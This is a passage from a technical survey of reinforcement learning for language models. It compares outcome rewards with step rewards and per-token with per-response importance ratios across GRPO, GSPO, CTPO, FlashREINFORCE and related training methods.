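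A learner that sees only the total must try all $A^H$ responses. With token rewards it can rule out many at once, because adding tokens never makes a response more likely. Once a prefix falls below $A^{-\xi}$, nothing that starts with it can be the best response. Zhong and colleagues put the number of tries at $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$. For ten tokens, a length of 20 and $\xi = 2$, that is 1,000 against $10^{20}$. (The proof appears to miss a factor of up to $H$, since a response can go wrong at any position, but that hardly matters next to a gap of this size.)

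This gap comes from the rewards, although Zhong and colleagues offer it as a reason to prefer the sequential model over the single-action model. A learner that treats every token as an action but receives only the total reward faces the same $A^H$. The token rewards are also unusually informative, because an ideal policy favors an early token only if good responses continue from it. The learner that faces $A^H$ has no pretrained model to start from and cannot infer one response's score from another's.

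### Recovering step rewards from totals

A year later, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume a fixed dataset of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that an old policy produced, each with its total reward, which is the sum of the true step rewards. The learner has a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The data must also cover any policy the learner might choose.

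*Coverage* measures how much more often a new policy $\pi$ does something than the old policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ did. Write $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and $d^{\pi}(\tau)$ for the probability that it produces the whole trajectory $\tau$. There are two coefficients:

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(\tau)}$$

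Suppose a robot goes left or right at each of 100 junctions, and both paths lead to the same next junction. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always goes left. At any one junction, the new policy goes left twice as often as the old one, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. But the old policy had a 1 in $2^{100}$ chance of going left every time, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is about $10^{30}$.

The method fits a reward function $\hat r$ to half the data by least squares, choosing the candidate whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed totals. It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half and runs any algorithm that expects them. With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated performance of a policy is at most a constant times

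$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

A good fit to the totals could hide errors that cancel, so it is surprising that the smaller coefficient is enough. For example, the fitted function might be 0.3 too high early in a trajectory and 0.3 too low later. The proof addresses this by using states that many trajectories share. Given the shared state, what came before is independent of what comes after, so the later errors cannot vary to offset the earlier ones. If the total error barely varies, neither part can vary much. This argument may fail at states the old policy seldom visited, but good coverage means the new policy seldom visits them either.

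To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Even a learner with step rewards needs about $C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. These bounds differ by a factor of $H^3$, so outcome feedback is no harder "up to polynomial factors". That factor is 1,000 for a ten-step derivation and more than $10^{11}$ for 5,000 tokens. It is an upper bound, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether anyone can remove it.

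The same paper proves that the advantages of any fixed policy, which can be estimated from new continuations, can safely replace the missing step rewards, because maximizing their sum leads to the same best policy as maximizing the original reward. Using expected returns, $Q(s,a)$, can instead favor a worse policy. Suppose one route has expected returns of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 after its three steps and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 1, where the last number for each is the actual outcome. The sums are 2.4 and 2.0, which ranks the first route higher even though its outcome is worse. If the starting value is 0.6, the advantages sum to 0.2 and 0.4, which ranks the routes correctly.

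### Coverage in text

In the token-level description of text, the state includes every token so far, so responses that diverge never reach the same state again. The last state and action together identify the whole response, which makes $C_{\text{sa}}$ as large as $C_{\text{traj}}$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimization, and they see more benefit in areas such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same state.

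Small changes to a language model can therefore ruin coverage. If training makes each token of a 5,000-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about $4 \times 10^{21}$ times more likely. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee and the corresponding one for step rewards are then useless in practice. If the old model never writes a step that the new model uses, the coefficient is infinite and no amount of data from the old model is enough.

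A learner that collects its own data can do better. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a single data distribution would cover every policy under consideration, and that the learner's function classes can represent the true rewards and values. Under these assumptions, the learner needs a polynomial number of outcome-scored trajectories, within about a factor of $H$ of a known guarantee for step rewards.

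They also construct a problem with only two steps in which the gap is exponential, so long traces are not the only source of difficulty. The rewards have a known form with $d$ unknown parameters. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough. With outcomes only, any algorithm needs a number of trajectories exponential in $d$ just to get within 0.1 of the best policy, because the total reward is as hard to learn as a function that is zero for almost every action and rises only near one hidden direction.

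Coverage also limits computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, start from the single-action model and count scored responses separately from generated ones. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. This is roughly the number of responses a trainer must draw from the base model to get a good one. They assume the learner adjusts the base model through a linear score with $d$ features and has access only to the features of responses it has sampled.

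Under these assumptions, a learner that explores deliberately can learn from a polynomial number of scored responses even if coverage is poor. But the number of responses it must generate is still at least on the order of the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that depends on how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the base model.

The sequential model can help here. If the best policy also has a suitable token-by-token form, an algorithm that explores at individual tokens can depend on coverage at each token instead of coverage of the whole response, but it has to restart from intermediate points. Suppose that the best policy is twice as likely as the base model to write each of 100 tokens. The ratio is 2 for each token but $2^{100}$ for the whole response. Foster and colleagues note that the two models are statistically equivalent because text has known, deterministic transitions.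 In their analysis, the sequential model reduces only the computation needed.

### Reasoning as a sequence of task choices

These results concern what some well-designed algorithm could achieve. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, February 2026) analyzes what ordinary policy-gradient training does. In its model, a response has $S$ steps. At each step the network picks a task, such as "copy the last token", from a fixed list, and the task determines the next token. Training changes only how often the network picks each task at each position. One sequence of tasks gives a correct answer on every prompt, though others may also succeed on some. The trainer uses REINFORCE with uniform credit and keeps only the responses that pass.

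The key quantity is the *task-advantage ratio*, $\rho$. It is the chance of success when the network picks a given task at a given step, divided by the chance when it picks something else. Let $p$ be the probability of picking the task and $p^+$ its frequency among successful responses. The expected change in the task's logit is

$$\eta\gamma^2\, p^+ (1-p)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ a constant of the model. The factors after $\eta\gamma^2$ simplify to $p^+ - p$, so training favors choices that are more common among successes than among all responses. If the network picks a task half the time and succeeds 60% of the time with it and 20% without it, $\rho$ is 3. The task appears in 75% of successes, and the signal is $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$.

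Barzilai and colleagues then assume that the correct task has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ at every step, that every wrong task has a ratio below 1, and that both bounds continue to hold as the network improves. Under these assumptions, training converges to the correct sequence in a number of iterations that grows as $(1 + 1/\alpha)S^2$, apart from a logarithm and a factor for the quality of the base model. A problem where each wrong choice leaves a chance $\lambda$ of recovery meets the condition, with $\alpha$ at least $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ however long the chain is.

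The quadratic count leaves out failed responses, which can make up most of the total. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the base model picks correctly half the time at each step. A 50-step response then succeeds with probability $0.75^{50}$, or about once in 1.8 million attempts. If the base model instead picks correctly 95% of the time, the response succeeds on 28% of attempts.

In other problems, the network often succeeds but learns almost nothing from it. The main example is parity, where the network must multiply a hidden subset of $d$ numbers, each either 1 or −1. It goes through the numbers in order and decides whether to include each one. Any wrong subset gives the right answer exactly half the time, so a correct decision at one position helps only if all the others are correct too. When the network starts with random choices, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-15}$ for 50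 numbers, and the training time is exponential in $d$.

Training can also converge to a poor solution. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the network writes two digits. The verifier accepts "1, 1" for either prompt and "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1. Let $p$ be the probability of writing a 1 at each step. Writing a 1 first leads to success with probability $p$, and writing a 2 first with probability $(1-p)/2$. These probabilities are equal at $p = 1/3$. If $p$ starts above $1/3$, the network converges to "1, 1" and is always right, but if $p$ starts below $1/3$, it converges to "2, 2" and is right half the time.

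This happens even with unlimited samples, so noise is not the cause. A perfect critic would not prevent it either. Below one third, the true advantage of writing a 1 is negative, because the network will probably follow it with a 2. The example depends on the network being unable to respond differently to different prompts. If it could, its failures on prompt 2 would push it toward "1, 1" on that prompt.

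Easier training problems can supply the missing signal. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer linear transformer that sees two chains of $n$ linked points and must name the end of the chain containing a given point. They assume exact gradients and a slight initial bias toward moving forward along a chain.

If a fixed share of the problems start within a few steps of the end, and the rest start far from it, a network trained on final answers learns to follow the chain in training time proportional to $n^2$. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away, the network barely changes until it has trained for a time exponential in $n$. This is because an untrained network is likely to jump between chains before it reaches the end, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end.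 A small improvement in its steps therefore has almost no effect on its score.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on systems of arithmetic equations without step rewards. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% of them after training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mix of only levels 1 to 10.

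### One bit per response

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines (September 2025), makes a different argument, based on how much information about the reward a REINFORCE update can contain. Given the training history so far, the log-probability gradient depends only on the sampled text, which the model produced without any new information about the reward. Anything new about the reward function must therefore come through the advantage, which provides at most one bit per response if the reward is 0 or 1.

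Learning whether a response is correct often provides less than one bit of information. It provides a full bit if the model solves the problem half the time, an average of 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time, and zero if it never succeeds.

Thinking Machines used the argument to predict that reinforcement learning needs very few trainable parameters. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full network, matched full training even at its smallest setting, about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model. At one bit per response, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million responses.

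The limit on information per response does not depend on length, so longer traces lower the maximum per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers pass-or-fail tasks that take more than a million output tokens, which yield less than one bit per million tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, every token provides a signal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) puts the maximum for that signal at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 128,000. Thinking Machines gives a typical loss of about one bit per token.

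Treating each token as an action does not raise the limit on how much information a new outcome can provide. A critic trained on the same outcomes can apply information from earlier responses to new ones, but it has no other source of information about the reward. Step scores from people or a stronger model add information, up to one bit for each pass-or-fail score.

A model's behavior can change a lot despite this limit. Twenty bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a million that the model already knows. Many of the bits in pretraining text, by comparison, concern wording that has no effect on whether an answer is right. Thinking Machines restricts the claim to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that learned to predict its observations, such as the results of tool calls, could get more information from each response.

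### Where the assumptions differ

| Result | Important assumptions | Cost with outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | No starting model; token rewards come from an ideal policy | $A^H$ scored responses |
| Jia and colleagues | Old data with good coverage; unlimited computation | Up to about $H^3$ times the worst-case minimum with step rewards |
| Chen and colleagues, two-step problem | Rewards of a known form; poor coverage | Exponential in the number of parameters |
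| Foster and colleagues | Linear scores; the learner sees only what it samples | Generated responses at least on the order of the coverage coefficient, up to a cap |
| Barzilai and colleagues | Policy gradient; fixed list of tasks | About $S^2$ iterations if correct steps have a clear advantage; otherwise possibly exponential, or a poor solution |

In the parity problem, a small number of outcomes is enough to identify the hidden subset, but policy-gradient training would take exponentially long to learn it from them. The answer is either 1 or −1, so a pass or a fail reveals the correct one, and each scored response gives one equation about the subset. For 50 numbers, 60 random prompts almost certainly determine the subset, and a computer can solve the equations in a moment. Jia and colleagues count only data and let the learner search all its candidate reward functions for the best fit,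 however long that takes.

Coverage explains most of the remaining disagreement. In Zhong and colleagues' problem, a learner with no starting model has almost no chance of sampling the best response. Coverage must also be very poor in the two-step problem, since otherwise the polynomial guarantee from the same paper would apply. In both problems, the learner with step rewards succeeds by exploiting their form, which a learner can't see from the totals.

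The papers also mean different things by step feedback. Jia and colleagues mean the individual rewards that add up to the total. When a program checks only the final answer, those rewards are zero until the last token, so seeing them separately adds nothing to outcome feedback. Trainers who collect step scores usually want a different kind of information, such as a judgment that line 12 is wrong or an estimate of the chance of success from that point. The theorem does not show that such scores are unnecessary. In the parity problem, for example, a teacher who marked each decision right or wrong would reveal the hidden subset in a single response.

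## Reusing old samples: one correction per response or per token

Treating each response as one action or as a sequence of actions gives the same gradient only if the model in training also wrote the responses. Usually, a slightly different version of the model wrote them. Developers correct for the difference with importance ratios, applying either one ratio to the whole response or a separate one to each token. That choice changes the update even when the only reward comes at the end.

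### Why the samples are out of date

Long responses take a long time to generate, so developers generate a large batch at once, split it into minibatches, and update the model once on each. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, split each batch into four. By the last minibatch, the model has changed three times since it wrote the responses.

Asynchronous training adds to the delay. The machines that write responses keep going with an older copy of the weights while other machines update the model. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, point out that a single response can then contain text from several versions of the model. (Both papers come from the Qwen team at Alibaba and have the same lead author.)

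Even identical weights can give different probabilities, because developers generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and train with another, such as Megatron, and the two do the arithmetic differently. The effect is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. In these models, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. Weight updates also change which experts the model uses. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, one update changed about 10% of the experts that the model activated for the same response.

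Importance sampling corrects for all of this by giving more weight to samples that the current model would produce more often than the old model did. Suppose the old model chose A and B equally often, the current model chooses A 60% of the time, and the chance of success is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The ratios of current to old probability are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The weighted average over old samples is $0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, which is the current model's success rate.

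### Four ratios

A response involves thousands of such choices. Let $\rho_t$ again be the importance ratio of token $t$. Researchers have combined these ratios in four main ways. The last column of the table shows the result for a response of 10,000 tokens in which every $\rho_t$ is 1.001.

| Ratio | Weight on token $t$ | Used in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | $w = \prod_{k=1}^{T} \rho_k$ | exact correction | about 22,000 |
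| Per token | $\rho_t$ | PPO, GRPO | 1.001 |
| Running product | $c_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \rho_k$ | CTPO | 1.1 at token 100, about 22,000 at the end |
| Length-normalized | $s = w^{1/T}$ | GSPO | 1.001 |

The full response ratio $w$ is the correct weight for the single-action model because multiplying the ordinary gradient estimate by $w$ gives an unbiased estimate of the current model's gradient. But if another response in the batch had a ratio of 0.999 on every token, its weight would be about 1/22,000, and the first response would count almost 500 million times as much. Han and Hu note that a few responses with large weights can dominate the average, so a large batch provides little more information than a small one.

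Some real ratios are above 1 and others below, which makes their products less extreme, but the products still spread out as responses get longer. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with responses of at most 8,000 tokens, in which the running product was outside the range from 0.5 to 5 for up to 20% of late tokens.

The per-token ratio avoids the product, but it estimates the gradient of a different objective. It corrects only the choice of token $t$, so in effect it measures how the reward would change if the current model chose that token and the old model wrote everything else.

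A two-step response shows the size of the resulting errors. Suppose each step has its own logit and the response succeeds only if both steps are right. The old model got each step right 50% of the time, and the current model gets each right 80% of the time, a much bigger change than one batch would normally produce. The true gradient for either logit is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$.

| Ratio | Mean estimate, first step | Mean estimate, second step |
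|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Per token | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Running product | 0.08 | 0.128 |
| Length-normalized, baseline 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The per-token estimate, $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.08$, is too low because the other step still succeeds at the old model's rate. The length-normalized estimate (shown without GSPO's division by length) also depends on the baseline, and would be 0.08 without one. The baseline doesn't affect the other three averages. All the estimates have the right sign here, and they would be much closer together with a more realistic change of policy.

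Han and Hu describe another weakness of the per-token ratio. The theory behind it guarantees that a small enough update produces a better model than the one that generated the samples. If numerical differences make the sampling copy of the model worse than the training copy, an update can improve on the sampling copy and still make the training copy worse.

### The running product

The running product follows from the sequential model. The current model's probability of reaching token $t$ doesn't depend on later tokens, so the correction at $t$ should include only the ratios up to $t$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the running product gives an unbiased gradient and has lower variance than the full ratio. The later ratios average 1 whatever came before, so including them only adds noise. When the two models are close, the full ratio has about $T/t$ times the variance of the running product,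 or 80 times for token 100 of 8,000.

The proof assumes that the trainer has an advantage for each token that depends only on the text so far. The experiments instead give every token the outcome advantage, which also depends on the continuation that the old model wrote. The running product corrects for the change in model only up to the current token, not over that continuation, which is why it gives 0.08 for the first step in the example above.

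Zhang and colleagues built the running product into an algorithm called CTPO. Because the logarithm of the product spreads out roughly as $\sqrt{t}$, they widen the clipping range at the same rate. The allowed range is about 0.98 to 1.05 at the first token and 0.14 to 55 at token 6,400. They trained two Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool and tested them on four competitions:

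| Model | GRPO | GSPO | CTPO, fixed clipping | CTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.2% | 47.7% | not reported | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.6% | 55.5% | 55.7% | 58.8% |

With fixed clipping, the running product scored within 0.2 points of GSPO on the larger model. Nearly all of the gain appeared only with the widening clipping range, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from a more accurate gradient and how much from a better rule for discarding samples.

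### GSPO

Qwen's Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) keeps GRPO's advantages but gives each response a single ratio, $s_i$, which is the geometric mean of its token ratios. Its objective is

$$J_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_i\big)\right]$$

Clipping therefore keeps or drops a whole response. Without clipping, the gradient is the same as GRPO's except that $s_i$ replaces $\rho_{i,t}$ as the weight on each token.

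Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The first is the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". The second is that importance sampling needs an average over many samples, while GRPO has only one sample from each next-token distribution. The second reason is weak, because one sample per prefix still gives an unbiased correction for that token, and training averages over many prefixes. GSPO's ratio does not follow from the principle, because the exact correction for a whole response is $w$, and taking its $T$-th root makes it biased. Zheng and colleagues take the root to keep the variance down and to allow one clipping range for responses of all lengths.

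The Qwen team tested GSPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. With the same compute, GSPO reached a higher training reward than GRPO and did better on mathematics and programming benchmarks. To train properly, GRPO also needed Routing Replay, a technique that records which experts the old model used and forces the current model to use the same ones when computing the ratios. GSPO trained stably without it, and the team later used GSPO for the Qwen3 models.

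GRPO's clipping range allowed each token ratio to fall 20% or rise 27%, whereas GSPO's allowed the geometric mean of a response's token ratios to fall 0.03% or rise 0.04%. In the example with ratios of 1.001, GRPO would keep every token, and GSPO would discard the whole response if its advantage were positive. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

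Another explanation is that GSPO works by discarding the right responses. The responses it keeps mostly have an $s_i$ very close to 1, so multiplying by $s_i$ hardly changes the gradient. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B by using $s_i$ only for clipping and not as a weight. The training curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped.

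In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) made the opposite comparison, keeping the geometric mean as a weight but not clipping. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on quite stale samples, accuracy on held-out problems fell substantially, as it did with no ratio. Per-token ratios preserved accuracy better. The paper's algorithm differs from GSPO in other ways, but together the two experiments suggest that the response-level clipping matters more than the response-level weight.

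GSPO's advantage over GRPO also seems to be smaller on models without experts. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B averages 33.7% with GSPO, 33.1% with the paper's GRPO/DAPO baseline and 34.2% with GPG, which uses no importance ratios. Qwen3-14B averages 44.8%, 43.9% and 44.0% respectively.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that sharing one ratio across a response obscures credit assignment at the token level. GRPO's token ratios don't assign this credit either, since they measure how much a token's probability has changed, not whether the token helped. A trainer who has a separate advantage for each token can combine these with GSPO's ratio by using GSPO-token, a variant from Zheng and colleagues. *HISPO* (2026) uses one ratio for each segment of a response.

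### When the token ratio is good enough

In July 2025 the Qwen team called GRPO's objective "ill-posed". Their December paper is kinder to token ratios and treats the token-level objective as an approximation to the response-level one. Write each ratio as $\rho_t = 1 + \delta_t$. Then

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

The approximation drops every product of two or more $\delta$s. Multiplying the right side by the reward and taking the gradient gives $R\sum_t \rho_t u_t$, which is the update with per-token ratios. So the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the response-level one.

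For this to work, the changes must be small in total, which is a stricter condition than each one being small. With $\delta_t = 0.001$, the approximation gives 1.1 for 100 tokens, where the exact product is 1.105. For 10,000 tokens it gives 11, and the exact product is about 22,000. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, bound the gap between the two gradients for a single response by

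$$|A|\,\big(e^{D}-1\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert u_t\rVert, \qquad D = \sum_{t=1}^{T}|\log \rho_t|$$

In the same example, the factor $e^D - 1$ is about 0.1 for 100 tokens and 22,000 for 10,000.

The paper also proposes a way to reduce $D$. A random test accepts some old tokens as if the current model had written them and sets their ratios to 1, while rejected tokens keep their usual ratios. The paper describes this method as unbiased, which is true of the accepted tokens alone but not of the mixture of accepted and rejected tokens. For example, suppose the old model chose between two options with equal probability, and the current model chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The method gives the options average weights of 0.5 and 0.275, a ratio of less than 2 to 1 when it should be 4 to 1.

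In their December paper, Zheng and colleagues split each token ratio into two factors, one for the numerical difference between the two programs and one for the updates since sampling. Both have to stay close to 1. Their experiments used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With one update per batch, a plain policy gradient with per-token ratios was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay. A drawback of Routing Replay is that the trainer optimizes the model with the recorded routing instead of the routing the model would otherwise use.

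Bai and colleagues prove that the per-token ratio can lead to the right final policy even if it gives the wrong gradient along the way. They add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_k$, and charge each token for the penalty from that point to the end of the response. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of a response by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For that policy,

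$$R - \beta \sum_{j=t}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_k(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

depends only on the text before token $t$. A continuation with a higher reward has a correspondingly higher penalty, so it no longer matters which model wrote it. The expected update is then zero, and under their assumptions it is zero for no other policy.

One assumption is that the network can adjust its probabilities separately after every prefix, which real networks can't do. The practical version of the algorithm also limits the penalties. It scored higher than GRPO in all seven comparisons that used stale samples, by up to 2.58 percentage points, and about the same with fresh samples.

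### Length, drift and whole-response filtering

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, bound the error in the objective itself. Let $J$ be the current model's true expected reward and $L$ the approximation that per-token ratios optimize. Then

$$|J - L| \le 2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\Big)^2 \le A_{\max}\,T^2\,\bar\kappa$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference between the two models' next-token distributions at position $t$, measured by total variation distance. The term $\bar\kappa$ is the average over positions of the largest KL divergence, another measure of that difference. The square of the length appears because a change at one position affects the text at all later positions.

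The bound is far too loose to guarantee anything in practice. In one of the paper's runs, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, the measured divergence was about $7 \times 10^{-4}$ per token, and that measure can only underestimate $\bar\kappa$. With $A_{\max} = 1$, the bound is over 45,000, even though the reward is only 0 or 1. The bound does support the idea that drift should be judged over the whole response.

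FlashREINFORCE, developed at Nvidia, does this while keeping the per-token correction. For each token the model wrote, it computes the KL divergence between the old and current probabilities of two outcomes, "this token" and "any other token". It averages these values over the response and discards the response if the average is above a threshold. It samples only one response per prompt and uses the average reward of the batch as its baseline.

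An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B applied the same threshold either to whole responses or to individual tokens. With whole responses, training was stable through 2,160 steps and ended with 53.1% accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition. With individual tokens, accuracy reached 51.9% and then fell to 26.3% by step 1,237, while the training reward fell from 0.18 to 0.01. Hu and colleagues explain that a token removed from the update stays in the text, so all later tokens still follow one that the current model might not have generated.

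They compared training with and without the filter on a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using per-token ratios in both cases. After about 5,900 updates, accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions was 33.7% with the filter and 30.6% without. The gap was much smaller through most of the first 4,000 updates, so a short experiment could easily have failed to show it.

The filter usually rejects few responses, only 0.13% in one run. In earlier runs, Hu and colleagues tried limits of 0.999 and 1.001 on the geometric-mean ratio, which rejected up to 99% of the data and caused training to collapse. Qwen's limits for GSPO were even tighter, but its training did not collapse, possibly because Qwen used samples that were at most a few updates old and GSPO's rule clips in only one direction for each sign of the advantage.

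### What clipping does to the baseline

Clipping causes another bias, which depends on whether the ratio is computed per token or per response. A baseline adds no bias when the weighted token gradients, $\rho_t u_t$, average to zero after every prefix, but they no longer do once the trainer clips the ratios.

In the choice where the old model picks A half the time and the current model picks it 60% of the time, the values of $u$ under the current model are +0.4 for A and −0.6 for B. With the correct ratios, the average is $0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. If the trainer caps ratios at 1.1, the average becomes −0.02. Adding 1 to every reward would then push the model away from A, even though both options gain the same reward.

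*Score centering*, which Han and Hu credit to Marek and Ryabinin, subtracts this leftover average at each prefix:

$$f(\rho_t)\,u_t \;-\; \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{old}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, f(\rho_v)\, u_v$$

where $f$ is the cap or other limit and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For one ratio per response, the corresponding sum would run over all possible responses, which is impossible to compute. But Han and Hu prove that it is also unnecessary if the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward. The advantages in a group then add up to zero, so subtracting the same vector from every response's gradient changes nothing.

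Per-token ratios lack this protection because the leftover average differs from prefix to prefix. Subtracting the group mean removes only the part that is the same for every prefix. If prefixes with a larger leftover average tend to lead to higher rewards, the bias remains.

### Averaging over responses or tokens

Trainers also have to combine token gradients from responses of different lengths. GRPO averages within each response and then across responses. Its 2025 successor DAPO averages over all tokens together. Dr. GRPO, also from 2025, removes GRPO's division by length, and common implementations divide by a fixed constant instead.

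Suppose a prompt has a correct response of 1,000 tokens and a wrong one of 4,000, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5.

| Method | Weight per token, long response relative to short | Total weight, long response relative to short |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, GSPO, FlashREINFORCE | 1/4 | 1 |
| DAPO | 1 | 4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 4 |

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer receives a quarter of the penalty it would receive in a 1,000-token one. Wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token when they are longer, and correct answers are rewarded more per token when they are shorter. Dr. GRPO removes this bias by not dividing by length, which gives the update that both the sequential and the single-action model imply. GSPO does divide by length, so by that standard it is not a strict single-action method.

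DAPO's denominator is the same for every token in the group, so it gives tokens the same relative weights as Dr. GRPO. Only the overall size of the update differs, because a group with longer responses has a larger denominator.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless found that averaging within responses was safer in their setup. When advantages sum to zero, averaging within responses gives success and failure equal total weight. Under per-token averaging, the weights sum to the covariance of reward and length divided by the mean length. In the example this is $-750/2{,}500 = -0.3$, so the negative updates outweigh the positive ones.

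To test the difference, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a Python tool and continued from the same checkpoint with each method for about 150 updates:

| | Mean length | Cut off at the limit | Tool calls per response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 2,573 tokens | 18.8% | 3.87 | 0.430 |
| Average within responses | 2,518 tokens | 17.2% | 4.01 | 0.477 |
| Average over all tokens | 3,947 tokens | 45.3% | 2.18 | 0.403 |

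Here, per-token averaging made the responses longer, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument for Dr. GRPO. The baseline is probably part of the reason. FlashREINFORCE compares responses across prompts, so hard problems with long, mostly wrong answers contribute many negative tokens. A baseline computed for each prompt removes much of this imbalance if the responses to that prompt have similar lengths.

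The imbalance alone does not explain the result, though. With fresh samples and a fixed divisor, the extra negative weight would average to zero, because each $u_t$ does. It can hurt training only through something the ideal gradient leaves out, such as small batches or stale samples. Dr. GRPO's averaging is better justified in theory, but this experiment shows that an update closer to the exact gradient can still be harder to train with.

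## Training runs that treat the whole response as one action

A trainer who treats the whole response as one action doesn't need a critic. Small experiments mostly find that the trainer loses little by leaving it out, although several test something slightly different from what their titles suggest. Large runs show that giving every token the same credit works at scale, but developers rarely repeat a large run with a critic to compare the results.

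### Short responses

In 2024, when PPO was the standard way to train on human preferences, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* for treating the whole response as one action. They argue that the problem reduces to a bandit because the reward model scores only finished responses and appending a token has a fully predictable effect. They also argue that variance is already low in a pretrained model, because most of its probability falls on a few sensible tokens, so using a critic to reduce it further does not justify the bias the critic adds.

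The first argument shows that a trainer can ignore partial responses, but it doesn't show that ignoring them loses nothing. A maze is just as predictable, and one could treat each complete route through it as a single action. A learner who did that wouldn't notice if a hundred failed routes all took the same wrong turn.

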